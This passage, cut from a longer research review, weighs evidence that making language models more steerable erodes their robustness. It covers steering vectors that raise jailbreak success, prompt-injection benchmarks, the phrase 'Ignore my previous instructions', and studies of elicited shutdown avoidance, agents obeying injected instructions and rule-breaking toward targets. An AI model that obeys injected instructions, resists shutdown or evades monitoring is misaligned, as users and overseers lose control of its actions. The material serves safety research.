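| Llama-2-7B, JSON | valid JSON 61% → 74% | 0% → 11.5% | 77% → 88.75% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, JSON | valid JSON 63% → 69% | 2% → 20% | 71% → 79.5% | 3.0 | 1.4 |
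| Gemma-7B, JSON | valid JSON 69% → 81% | 3.25% → 15.5% | 71% → 90.25% | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Attack success rose in all twelve comparisons. The JSON results are the more surprising ones because an output format has no obvious connection with refusal. Llama-2-7B fulfilled none of the 400 direct requests without steering, but it fulfilled some with the formatting vector.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the tests on other models are small. Xiong and colleagues used 50 harmful requests to test the compliance vector on a version of Llama-3-8B with hardened safety training and on GPT-OSS-20B, a newer open model from OpenAI. Direct attack success rose from 0 to 2 percent (one request) on the Llama model and from 0 to 6 percent (three requests) on GPT-OSS-20B. Under the adaptive attack, it rose from 52 to 70 percent and from 62 to 84 percent, and these larger increases are harder to attribute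 to chance. They also ran two other adaptive attacks on Llama-2-7B, again with 50 requests. The compliance vector raised the success rate from 10 to 20 percent for one attack and from 20 to 34 percent for the other, while the JSON vector raised it to 14 and 26 percent.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. On a different set of harmful prompts, the unsteered Llama-3-8B refused 25 percent according to one automatic judge and 86 percent according to another. Steering toward compliance lowered these rates to 11 and 30 percent.

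Xiong and colleagues may also have chosen a compliance vector strong enough to do more damage than a careful developer would accept. They tested several strengths on Llama-3-8B, looking for good answers to harmless questions and few refusals of 100 harmful ones, whereas a developer worried about safety would have wanted many refusals of the harmful ones. They chose a strength of about 1.3, at which answer quality matched the unsteered model's. A weaker vector might have given a better trade-off, but they ran the main experiment at only one strength.

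### Is the exchange rate constant?

The direct exchange rates for the compliance vector, meaning the safety lost per point of control gained, range from 1.3 to 18.3. If control and safety drew on one fixed total, we might expect the rate to be the same everywhere. The highest rate, for Llama-3-8B, is unreliable because it rests on two refusals in 100 prompts. The true refusal rate could be as high as about 7 percent, so the model may have gained as much as 7 points of control. Its exchange rate would then be about 5, still well above Gemma's.

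Measuring changes in log-odds instead of percentage points doesn't make the compliance vector's exchange rates agree across models. A defender of the law could prefer log-odds because they treat a move from 2 to 4 percent as a bigger change than a move from 50 to 52. Under the adaptive attack, the JSON vector's rates in log-odds are 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0, and sampling error could account for the differences. The compliance vector's rates are 3.6 for Llama-2-7B, 0.6 for Gemma and zero for Llama-3-8B, where the last refusal was removed, which counts as an infinite gain in log-odds.

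A better objection is that base models might lose different amounts of robustness for the same gain in steerability. A strict law would apply to a fixed base model, so the right test is to compare different steering vectors with the same purpose in one model.

Xiong and colleagues ran a small test on Llama-3-8B with a second compliance vector, built from 50 harmless instructions paired with helpful openings and 50 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Direct attack success was 4 percent without steering, 36 percent with the original vector and 5 percent with the mixed one. Under the adaptive attack, the rates were 73, 93 and 76 percent. (The baselines in this run differ slightly from those in the table.) The mixed vector therefore avoided most of the increase in attack success. Whether it still reduced refusals of harmless prompts is much less clear, because those refusal rates were 2, 0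 and 1 percent, which differ by only one or two prompts. Gemma would have been more informative, because it refused 18 percent of harmless prompts and so left more room for improvement.

### Five methods on four models

Goyal and Daumé chose a task with more room for improvement. They steered four models of up to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing innocent requests that sound dangerous, and they compared five ways of building the steering vector. In the main comparison, every method used information about harmful requests. Four methods learned from examples in which the model refuses such requests. The fifth removed the part of its vector that lies along the model's direction for refusing harmful requests.

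They tested the model's general abilities (*general specificity*), its responses to plainly worded harmful requests (*control specificity*) and its responses to jailbreaks (*robust specificity*). For the jailbreak test, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 known jailbreaks, giving 2,500 attacks.

Goyal and Daumé surveyed twelve earlier papers on steering and steering benchmarks. Most had checked general specificity, two had checked control specificity, and none had checked whether safety held up under attack. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a stress test for steering methods, similarly argues that researchers put too much weight on whether steering works on clean prompts and too little on whether it stays usable under deployment conditions.

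Steering reduced Llama-3.1-8B's safety more on jailbreaks than on plain harmful requests. Without steering, the model answered 84 percent of the innocent requests, and the methods raised this by 4 to 10 points. Its safety score on plain harmful requests started at 97 percent and changed by between −10 and +1 points. On the jailbreaks, the score started at 55 percent and fell by 19 to 30 points. It fell by 25 points even with the method that removed the true-refusal direction, so that precaution did little here. Every method also lowered the other three models' safety scores on jailbreaks, by 5 to 18 points.

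The same data provide the best evidence in these experiments for a model-specific law, because within each model, five quite different methods lost roughly the same amount of safety per point of compliance gained. On Llama-3.1-8B, they lost 2.8 to 4.8 points of jailbreak safety for each point of innocent compliance gained. The range was 1.3 to 1.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.9 to 1.1 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.3 to 0.6 on Llama-3.2-3B.

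The pattern doesn't hold when the gain is measured on a second set of innocent requests that differs from the training data. On that set, removing the true-refusal direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance by 57 points, from 43 to 100 percent, for an exchange rate of 0.4. Another method gained only 5 points, for a rate of 4.6, and a third made the model refuse more innocent requests and still reduced its jailbreak safety. A conserved quantity shouldn't depend so much on the choice of innocent requests.

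The five methods might also fail alike for a simpler reason: none of them was tuned on jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé tuned the strength and position of every vector to separate harmless requests from plain harmful ones. When they plotted the models' internal states, harmful requests inside a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. They mention tuning on jailbreaks as a natural remedy but warn that it may not work against new attacks.

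### How a harmless vector weakens refusal

A model's first few words usually determine whether it refuses or answers. Xiong and colleagues found that their vectors changed the model's token probabilities most in the first few tokens, especially on harmful prompts, and that the change then levelled off. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that starts like an answer tends to continue as one. This would explain the damage from the JSON vector, which makes a reply more likely to open with a bracket than with an apology.

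Xiong and colleagues also found that steering changed how the model represents requests. Before steering, a simple classifier could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by the model's internal states with high accuracy. In a two-dimensional map of one late layer, the compliance vector moved 60.8 percent of the harmful prompts onto the harmless side of the boundary, and the JSON vector moved 58.2 percent. Such maps distort distances, and the researchers offer this one only as an illustration.

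*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the overlap between steering vectors and the model's refusal direction, a measurement missing from both findings above. By the calculation in the previous section, this overlap should determine the damage. The researchers steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards or away from traits such as openness, flattery and self-awareness. They found the refusal direction by subtracting the average internal state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones.

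Steering raised attack success by as much as 57 percent or lowered it by as much as 50 percent, depending on the trait. Vectors for flattery and openness generally made the models easier to attack, while a vector for cooperating with other AI systems made them harder to attack. Vectors that overlapped more with the refusal direction tended to lower attack success, and this overlap predicted a vector's effect much better than the meaning of the trait did. Under the attack that showed the pattern most clearly, the correlation between overlap and effect on attack success was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The smallest model showed no such relation.

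The effect was also larger in larger models. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the fitted line implies that a vector slightly opposed to refusal (a cosine of −0.1) raises attack success by about 19 points more per unit of strength than a vector at right angles to refusal. In Llama-2-7B, the difference is under 4 points. The unit of strength isn't quite the same in every model, because the vectors have different lengths, but the trend also holds across the three larger Qwen models. If it continues, steering could be riskier in the much larger models that companies deploy.

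Some vectors made the model more resistant to attack, so more control doesn't always mean less safety. Those vectors may have drawbacks, though. The one for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed towards refusal and reduced attack success, but it also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

### Removing the harmful part of a vector

If the overlap causes the damage, subtracting it from the steering vector should undo the damage. When Li and colleagues tried this, the average effect of steering on attack success shrank by only 15 to 25 percent in the five larger models. They attributed the small reduction to the two complications mentioned in the previous section, multiple refusal directions and the effects of later layers, and concluded that there is a "fundamental trade-off between controllability and safety".

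Five months later, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), by two members of the same group, reported a much better repair. The method still subtracts a direction from the steering vector, but it searches for that direction instead of assuming it is known. The search starts from a candidate direction, removes that component from the steering vector, and measures how the model's probabilities change on three sets of prompts. On harmful prompts, including some inside jailbreaks, it makes refusal as likely as it can under two constraints. On prompts about the steered trait, the model's output must stay close to what the original vector produced, and on harmless prompts, refusal must not become more likely than in the unsteered model. Whenever a candidate violates a constraint, the search gives that constraint more weight.

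They tested the cleaned vectors on three traits and seven attack conditions, three of which involved attacks that the search had not used. These are the average attack success rates:

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
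| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The cleaned vectors kept most of their steering effect. They moved the traits 105 percent as far as the originals on Qwen2.5-7B, 88 percent as far on Qwen2.5-14B and 113 percent as far on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over both directions of steering. Refusal rates on harmless but borderline requests stayed within about 3 percentage points of the unsteered models' rates. The weakest results were on Qwen2.5-14B, where steering towards the traits lost about a quarter of its effect, and on Llama-3.1-8B, where attacks still succeeded 8.3 percent of the time for the worst combination of trait and attack, compared with 4.7 percent without steering.

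Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest counterexample in these experiments to a strict law that more steerability means less robustness. With the same base model, the operator gained control over a trait while attack success fell by almost 9 points and false refusals rose by at most 1 point. Anyone defending the law would have to identify some other quantity that got worse by a matching amount.

This result doesn't rule out a conditional frontier. The search rewards refusal beyond the unsteered model's level, so the cleaned vector both steers the trait and makes the model more cautious. A vector devoted entirely to caution might have made Qwen2.5-7B even safer, in which case steering the trait does lower the level of safety the model could reach. A comparison with the unsteered model can't settle this, because that model is probably not the safest one that the same methods could produce.

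Li and Kasneci's other tests suggest that the parts of a vector are hard to separate cleanly. For one trait on Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the constraint on false refusals raised them by 13 points, while dropping both constraints raised them by 50 points and turned the steering effect negative. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions instead of one lowered attack success by only 2 more points and more than halved the steering effect.

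Their figures for the original vectors also show that a single refusal score doesn't explain every result. If it did, reversing the sign of a vector that weakens refusal should strengthen refusal. The Qwen models mostly behaved this way, but on Llama-3.1-8B, steering strongly in either direction made several of the attacks more successful.

### Side effects beyond refusal

Refusal is only one of the behaviours that a vector can disturb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark that steers one behaviour and measures all the others, using 18 datasets in nine areas. They ran five steering methods on three main models. If *y* is a model's score on a dataset before steering and *y*′ is its score afterwards, their measure of side effects, which they call *entanglement*, is

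√(average of (*y*′ − *y*)²)

over all the datasets outside the area that the vector targets.

Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or trying to prolong the conversation, changed the most, along with moral and political judgements, while reasoning scores changed by less than 2 percent on average. Vectors intended to reduce false statements shifted one model's political answers 25 percent to the right and another's 28 percent to the left. On Llama-3.1-8B, a vector that reduced contradictions between the model's answers and the text it was given also partly jailbroke the model.

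These results don't support a conserved total. The formula squares each change, so an improvement counts as much as a loss, and a vector that reduced false statements on Llama-3.1-8B also improved some of the social behaviours. The ratio of intended effect to side effects also varied widely. One method scored 8.4 when it reduced bias on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.4 when it did the same on Llama-3.1-8B.

Siu and colleagues also tried *conditional steering*, which applies the vector only when a prompt puts the model in an internal state similar to those produced by the prompts the vector is meant for. This reduced side effects compared with steering chosen purely for effectiveness, and it was similarly or more effective in most areas. It worked badly for bias, because those prompts resembled ordinary ones so closely that the method often applied the vector at the wrong time. They suggest that side effects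 arise because models pack more concepts into the internal state than it has dimensions, but they present this as a hypothesis they can't confirm with their data.

Siu and colleagues, in one part of the benchmark, and other researchers have deliberately steered models to remove refusals. This shows that steering can damage safety, but not that steering for other purposes necessarily does.

### Paying with helpfulness

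Steering a model towards caution usually makes it less helpful, as in the theorem of Wolf and colleagues. *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) was an early attempt to reduce this loss, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers another model grades out of 10.

Their method, *KL-then-steer*, trains the model before steering it. During training they add steering vectors of random strength and penalize the model if its answers to ordinary questions differ from those of the original, unsteered model. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. After this training, the vectors still worked on jailbreaks, which looked unlike the training questions, so the model had not learned to ignore steering altogether.

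Without steering, the original model scored 6.53 for helpfulness, and ordinary jailbreaks succeeded 20.3 percent of the time. To lower that rate to 17.6 percent, Stickland and colleagues had to steer the model so hard that its helpfulness fell to 4.67. The trained model reached 17.7 percent with a helpfulness score of 6.43, avoiding almost all of that loss. Training helped much less against a stronger attack, which succeeded against the original model 92 percent of the time. Lowering that rate to 74 percent reduced helpfulness to 4.67 in the original model and 5.17 in the trained one.

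They got a similar benefit without the special training by steering only the prompts that a separate classifier flagged as unsafe. This lost a little robustness but kept much more of the model's helpfulness. They say that a trade-off remains and that none of their combinations brought jailbreaks close to zero. Still, they improved the trade-off between robustness and helpfulness, and later conditional steering methods continue the same idea.

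*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved a different trade-off. Its vectors make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers. The attack is a user's prompt that tries to keep the concept out. Robustness here means continuing to follow the operator's instructions, and the experiment doesn't involve harmful requests.

Steering vectors normally act on every token, including those the model generates. Bao and colleagues trained vectors that act on only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The difference in performance between the two kinds of vector was largest in mathematics. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97 percent of a set of school problems without steering, 7 percent with ordinary vectors and 78 percent with prompt-only ones. On Gemma-2-9B the figures were 93, 9 and 68 percent. Written instructions to mention the target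 concept did less damage than either kind of vector, but were the easiest for a user to override.

The ordinary vectors resisted the attack best at full strength. Weakening them preserved more ability but reduced resistance. Bao and colleagues found that the prompt-only vectors balanced ability and resistance better than ordinary vectors at any strength they tried, but they note that neither kind fully resolves the conflict. The prompt-only vectors also had trouble with long prompts on the smaller models. On mathematics prompts of about a thousand tokens, they steered Gemma-2-9B less well than ordinary vectors did (0.49 against 0.64 out of 2) but steered Qwen2.5-32B better (1.04 against 0.75).

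### One model, many possible vectors

The main strength of these experiments is that they compare a model with itself. Comparisons between different models can mislead, because a more obedient model may also have had different training data or less safety training. When Xiong and colleagues added a JSON vector to Llama-2-7B, the weights and the harmful requests stayed the same. Chance in sampling and errors by the judge could explain a difference of one or two requests, but not a rise from none to 46 out of 400, so the vector caused the rise. By subtracting part of a vector, Li and Kasneci also showed which part is responsible.

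The experiments can't rule out a better vector, since each study tried only a few ways of making one. A failed attempt is weak evidence, because the repair by subtraction first removed about a fifth of the effect, then nearly all of the damage once the researchers searched for a better direction.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that better vectors can improve steering only up to a limit. A space with *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more than *d* independent concepts, some of their directions must overlap, so no set of vectors can give perfectly clean control of every concept.

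The argument is sound, but it leaves open which concepts must overlap and by how much. In a layer of Llama-3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, refusal could have one dimension to itself while all other concepts, however many, shared the remaining 4,095. Steering any of those concepts would then disturb some of the others but not the refusal direction at that layer.

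## Comparisons between models that follow instructions more and less readily

The steering experiments changed one model at a time. Comparisons between models test the weakest of the three claims, that more steerable models tend to be less robust. They can also include commercial models whose internal states outsiders cannot access.

### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin (2025) give a reason to expect such a correlation in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column in a computer science magazine. Alignment training teaches a model to distinguish good behaviour from bad, and they argue that the better a model does this, the easier it may be for an adversary to swap the two.

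In the strongest version of the argument, a model can't reliably avoid bad answers unless it represents what makes them bad. Alignment training sharpens the distinction between good and bad answers and separates it from the model's other representations, such as those of facts and grammar. An adversary can then reverse a well-aligned model's values while keeping its abilities, whereas trying this on a poorly aligned model also disturbs the other representations and leaves the model confused.

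One of the three attacks the column outlines adds a steering vector to the model's internal state. The column claims that this works better on better-aligned models but supports the claim only with a drawing, in which the states that lead to pro-Putin answers are well separated from the others in a strongly aligned model and mixed with them in a weakly aligned one. For jailbreaks, West and Aydin rely on Wolf and colleagues' theorem about long prompts and on the related experiments, in which RLHF made good and bad text easier to tell apart.

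In the last attack, the adversary asks the aligned model to make slanted sentences neutral, and it complies. The adversary then trains a second model on the pairs of slanted and neutral sentences in reverse, so that it turns neutral text into slanted text. The evidence is two requests to ChatGPT, which refused to justify the attack on Ukraine but agreed to remove a justification. A better-aligned model probably would produce better pairs, but the attack reveals little about robustness in any of the senses used here, because the aligned model does nothing its operator forbids.

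The paradox should hold when an adversary can edit the model's internal state, as simple geometry shows. Suppose the model's good and bad states form two bell-shaped clusters with the same standard deviation, their centres *m* standard deviations apart and the boundary halfway between them. A push of *a* standard deviations towards the bad cluster moves a share Φ(*a* − *m*/2) of the good states across the boundary, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its mean. Such an adversary can measure *m* and push by exactly that much, which moves 69 percent of the good states across when *m* = 1 and 98 percent when *m* = 4, as the paradox predicts.

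Suppose instead that the adversary can push by only 1, whatever the distance. The share that crosses then falls from 69 percent to 16 percent as the separation grows. Separation hinders this adversary, although it helped the previous one, much as widely separated image classes make a robust classifier possible. The paradox is therefore most plausible for open-weight models, where attackers can push as hard as they like. For attackers who can only write prompts, it depends on how far a prompt can push, which Wolf and colleagues tried to estimate.

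Measurements support the paradox's premise better than its conclusion. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that hallucination, deception and power-seeking were among the easiest behaviours to amplify with a vector, so bad behaviour does seem to be steerable. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a vector built from one narrow task made models broadly misaligned, and that their harmful answers were more coherent than those of models fine-tuned for the same purpose. That is close to the wholesale reversal the paradox describes. But *What Can We Actually Steer?* also found no correlation between the size of the separation and the success of steering, which counts against the idea that a larger separation makes a model easier to steer.

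In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer on a set of multiple-choice questions less than 1 percent of the time under an ordinary system prompt, and 99 percent of the time when prompted to predict what a misaligned AI would choose. The model can clearly distinguish good answers from bad ones. The result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would act like a misaligned AI, because the second prompt called for a prediction about another AI.

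A direct test would build the best inverting vector for each of several checkpoints from one alignment run, then measure how strong the vector has to be and how much general ability the model keeps. Running the same jailbreaks on every checkpoint would show whether the limited adversary succeeds more or less often as alignment training continues.

### Qwen3 before and after instruction training

Hoscilowicz's measurements come closer to such a test, because they compare versions of the same model. Alibaba released Qwen3 in a *base* version, which only continues text, an *instruct* version trained to follow prompts, and a *thinking* version trained to reason at length. Hoscilowicz tested each version on 76 scenarios designed to elicit behaviour that is useful for almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown, escaping monitoring or copying itself. Each scenario ended with a short suffix that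 either encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act or forbade deception, replication and resistance to shutdown. Another model judged whether each response showed such behaviour.

| Model | Power-seeking when encouraged | When forbidden | Gap | Better suppression than base | Easier elicitation than base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30B base | 60.00% | 25.35% | 34.65 | – | – |
| 30B instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% | 78.87 | 22.53 | 21.69 |
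| 30B thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% | 69.01 | 21.12 | 13.24 |
| 4B base | 65.91% | 23.53% | 42.38 | – | – |
| 4B instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% | 67.60 | 19.30 | 5.92 |
| 4B thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% | 71.83 | 13.67 | 15.78 |

Hoscilowicz measures steerability by the gap, which grew by 44.22 points from base to instruct in the larger model. The last two columns show that 22.53 points of that growth came from better suppression, which anyone worried about safety would welcome. The other 21.69 points came from easier elicitation, which also helps someone who wants the bad behaviour. This looks like a trade-off in which each point of better suppression comes with about one point of easier elicitation.

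The rate differs in the other rows. For each point of better suppression, elicitation became easier by 0.96 points in the 30B instruct model, 0.63 in the 30B thinking model, 0.31 in the 4B instruct model and 1.15 in the 4B thinking model. Some of this spread must be noise. The published percentages suggest that the judge scored about 71 usable answers for most models but only 44 for the 4B base model under encouragement, since base models sometimes produce gibberish. With about 70 answers each, the 95 percent range for the 30B instruct model is roughly 12 to 33 points for suppression and 7 to 36 for elicitation. The true value for the 4B instruct model, measured at 5.92 points, could easily be zero.

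Before instruction training, the larger model appeared to resist the suffix largely because it failed to act on it. When the suffix encouraged power-seeking, 40 percent of the 30B base model's usable answers were neither power-seeking nor refusals. In the instruct version, that share was under 6 percent, while refusals rose from zero to 12.68 percent. Training made the model more likely to either comply or refuse, and it mostly complied.

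These comparisons don't measure resistance to an attack, because nobody optimized the encouraging suffix and no prompt contained both suffixes. Anyone can type either suffix, so the gap measures how much both operators and attackers can change the model's behavior. A better experiment would put the forbidding text in the system prompt and the encouraging text in the user's message, then test which one the model follows. A model with a gap of 79 points might follow the operator nearly every time.

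### Do better instruction-followers obey injected instructions?

In a prompt injection attack, the operator's and the attacker's instructions appear in the same prompt. *Silent Egress* (2026) states the pessimistic view most sharply, arguing that a model that followed instructions perfectly would carry out injected ones exactly as written. Its experiments used only one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so they did not test whether models that follow instructions better are more vulnerable.

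The argument depends on what "following instructions" means. An employee asked to summarize a letter doesn't follow instructions better by doing what the letter demands. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports a similar test, in which the operator asked for a clearer version of a sentence that was itself a command. Llama-3.3-70B, which scores fairly well on ordinary instruction-following, rewrote the sentence correctly only 19.8 percent of the time. When it obeyed the command instead of editing it, it failed at steerability as much as at robustness. Only testing can show whether models that score well on instruction benchmarks have learned to obey their operator or to obey any imperative sentence.

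*Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of eight models. Each model received a user's question and a search result containing the answer, with a second question injected at the end of the search result. If a model's accuracy on the user's question is *A* without the injection and *A*₁ with it, the performance drop is (*A* − *A*₁)/*A*. If its accuracy on the injected question is *A*₂, then *A*₁/(*A*₁ + *A*₂) measures how much it favours the user's question over the injected one. A model that falls from 80 to 60 percent on the user's question and gets 20 percent on the injected one has a performance drop of 25 percent and scores 75 percent on the second measure.

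Scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instruction-following, didn't predict robustness. Llama-2-70B-Chat scored highest of the models with an AlpacaEval score (92.66 percent), but Vicuna-33B, with 88.99 percent, was more robust. Zephyr-7B scored 90.60 percent and was the least robust of all. Alpaca-7B, which scored only 26.46 percent, was also among the least robust.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of putting a phrase like "Ignore my previous instructions" before the injected question. The three most robust models lost the most accuracy, and the least robust hardly changed. They concluded that models that understand the prompt better may be easier to compromise with the right words. That may be true, but a model that already answers the injected question has little accuracy left to lose, so the least robust models could hardly have shown a large drop.

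Those models are long out of date. *Meta-SecAlign* reports newer comparisons, mostly as a baseline for its training defence. Among three Llama models without that defence, the one that followed instructions best had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark. The table below uses the paper's results on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks for assistants with tools and 949 pairings of a task with an injection. An attack succeeds if the assistant calls the tool the attacker wanted.

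| Model | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Open models without the defence* | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 56.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7% | 26.7% |
| *Commercial systems* | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.4% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% | 2.3% |

The four open models rank in the same order on task completion and attack success. What *WASP* calls "security by incompetence", where weaker models resist attacks because they can't carry them out, probably explains part of this but not all, since task completion doubled from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.6-27B while attack success rose almost eightfold.

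The commercial systems are exceptions to this pattern. Gemini 3 Pro completed the most tasks of any model in the table and resisted nearly all the injections. The providers may run filters that outsiders can't see, so these results are evidence about whole systems, not models alone. The systems were also much less resistant on SEP, a benchmark of over 9,000 short texts, each with a different injected instruction. Attacks there succeeded 74.6 percent of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 52.6 percent against GPT-5.

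GPT-5 can also be compared with itself, because users can set how much it reasons. On SEP, the quality of its ordinary answers was 78.2 percent with no reasoning, 73.5 percent with a little and 76.8 percent with a lot. Attacks succeeded 52.8, 64.5 and 52.6 percent of the time, respectively. The setting with the worst answers was also the easiest to attack, the reverse of what we would expect from a trade-off. The differences in quality are small, and the order of the settings changes on other benchmarks, so this is only weak evidence against a trade-off.

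Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a larger sample in *INFUSE*. They gave 19 models 40 long computing tasks, such as repairing software or setting up a server, and hid injections in the files and command outputs the models would encounter. In 26,220 attacked runs without defences, a model acting as judge found that the injection had influenced the agent's actions 19.6 percent of the time, averaged over models. Among the 16 models plotted, attack success had a correlation of −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable models were, if anything, slightly safer, but with so few models the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.25.

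The share of user tasks a model completes when it isn't under attack is a better stand-in for steerability than its MMLU-Pro score, which doesn't measure obedience. Across the 18 models with published rates for both, the calculated correlation between task completion and attack success is 0.07, so task completion tells you almost nothing here about how easily somebody can hijack a model. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite all completed 92.5 percent of the tasks, but attacks succeeded against them 26.3, 12.6 and 41.9 percent of the time, respectively. Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5-Turbo both completed 17.5 percent, with attack success rates of 29.9 and 16.8 percent.

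Nguyen and colleagues report that GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a legitimate part of the job and carried it out alongside the requested work. This is worrying because GPT-5 still completed the user's task in 94.3 percent of the attacked runs, so many users would have noticed nothing wrong.

Both studies used mostly prewritten attacks, which are easier to resist than skilled people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't reveal the attack in its final message. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and capability and robustness were only weakly correlated. Some attacks succeeded against each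 model. Even at a 0.5 percent success rate, an attacker needs only about 200 attempts on average, which isn't many with a script.

Following instructions well can also help protect a model, since an operator can tell it to ignore instructions in files and web pages. In 2023, Li and colleagues found that such a warning helped some models and not others. In *INFUSE*, explicit warnings cut average attack success from 58.2 to 14.3 percent on a subset of especially effective attacks against five models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most vulnerable model overall, benefited most. Its attack success rate fell by 68.6 points, and its task-completion score rose by 42.4 points. Gemma-3-12B also became safer, but its task-completion score fell by 16.9 points.

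*Robustness via Referencing* (2025) uses instruction following in another way. It prompts the model to state which instruction each part of its answer responds to, then keeps only the parts that respond to the original request. The method depends on the model following this extra instruction accurately, so here too a more steerable model should be more secure.

### What else differs between the models

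Two models that differ in how readily they follow instructions nearly always also differ in size, training data, safety work and release date. Gemini 3 Pro is newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash and comes from a more expensive line, and Google had more time to train it against prompt injections. Any of these differences could have lowered the attack success rate from 27.9 percent for Flash to 2.3 percent for Pro, while something else made Pro more useful.

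Model size alone doesn't consistently predict safety. In *INFUSE*, the larger model was safer in the Llama and Gemma families, but the smallest Qwen model was the safest of the Qwen models, though it was also from a newer generation. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) measures a related behavior, whether agents break rules to reach a target. In 12.5 percent of cases, OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model behaved safely and the larger one didn't. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, the larger model behaved safely and the smaller one didn't in 16.2 percent of cases, while the reverse happened in only 1.2 percent.

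Safety effort is probably the most serious confound, because it can hide a real trade-off. If better instruction-following makes models easier to hijack, and developers therefore give their best models the most security training, a comparison of finished products would show no correlation between instruction-following and vulnerability, or a negative one. The order among the four open models in the AgentDojo table is consistent with this explanation, since their developers may have done less to protect them. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that nobody had yet trained those models to prioritize instructions by source.

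The software around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their simple test program and repeated them, with the same models, in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of the 456 attacks worked again. Some would have failed on any second try, but a drop that large suggests that the change of tools explains part of it. Spending limits can also distort the figures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in *INFUSE*, 3.2 percent, because many of its runs hit a cost cap before they finished.

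The ideal experiment would train models of several sizes with the same complete recipe. *Meta-SecAlign* describes this experiment but reports that it was too expensive, so its comparison assumes that models in the same series were trained similarly.

### Changing only the training

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, avoids some of these problems because the models being compared share the same starting model.

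*Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested JATMO, a method that trains a model for a single task so that it never learns to follow instructions in general. Attacks succeeded up to 90 percent less often than against GPT-3.5. Some still worked, apparently because the models had already learned from web text to respond to words like "ignore" and "rewrite". The JATMO models that wrote better text were also easier to attack. These results are evidence that steerability and vulnerability are correlated, but GPT-3.5 is a poor control because it differs from the JATMO models in much more than how readily it follows instructions.

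Developers usually want a safe general model that also does a particular job well. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the people doing it mean no harm. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used vectors built from harmless examples instead of fine-tuning.

Harmless data doesn't always have that effect. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) took a model already damaged by harmful training and trained it on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject. This lowered its misalignment score to about 41, while the best steering vector only lowered it to 50, and neither repaired the model completely. *Meta-SecAlign* also uses training examples without harmful requests, which teach models to ignore injected instructions.

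A possible explanation is that fine-tuning partly overwrites whatever the model learned most recently, whether that was refusals from safety training or harmful habits from harmful training. If so, refusals weaken because the model forgets them, not because the developer gained control, and mixing refusal examples into the new data should protect them. If refusals weakened just as much with those examples mixed in, the case for a forced trade-off would be stronger.

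Chang and colleagues, who define steerability as distance from the requested text, found that models change attributes together even when a user wants to change them separately. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B also made it more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when the request was for harder and more formal text, and 0.535 when it was for harder but less formal text. Larger models were better at matching the size of a requested change but had almost as many side effects.

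Chang and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B to reduce the error directly, using only reading difficulty and formality:

| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
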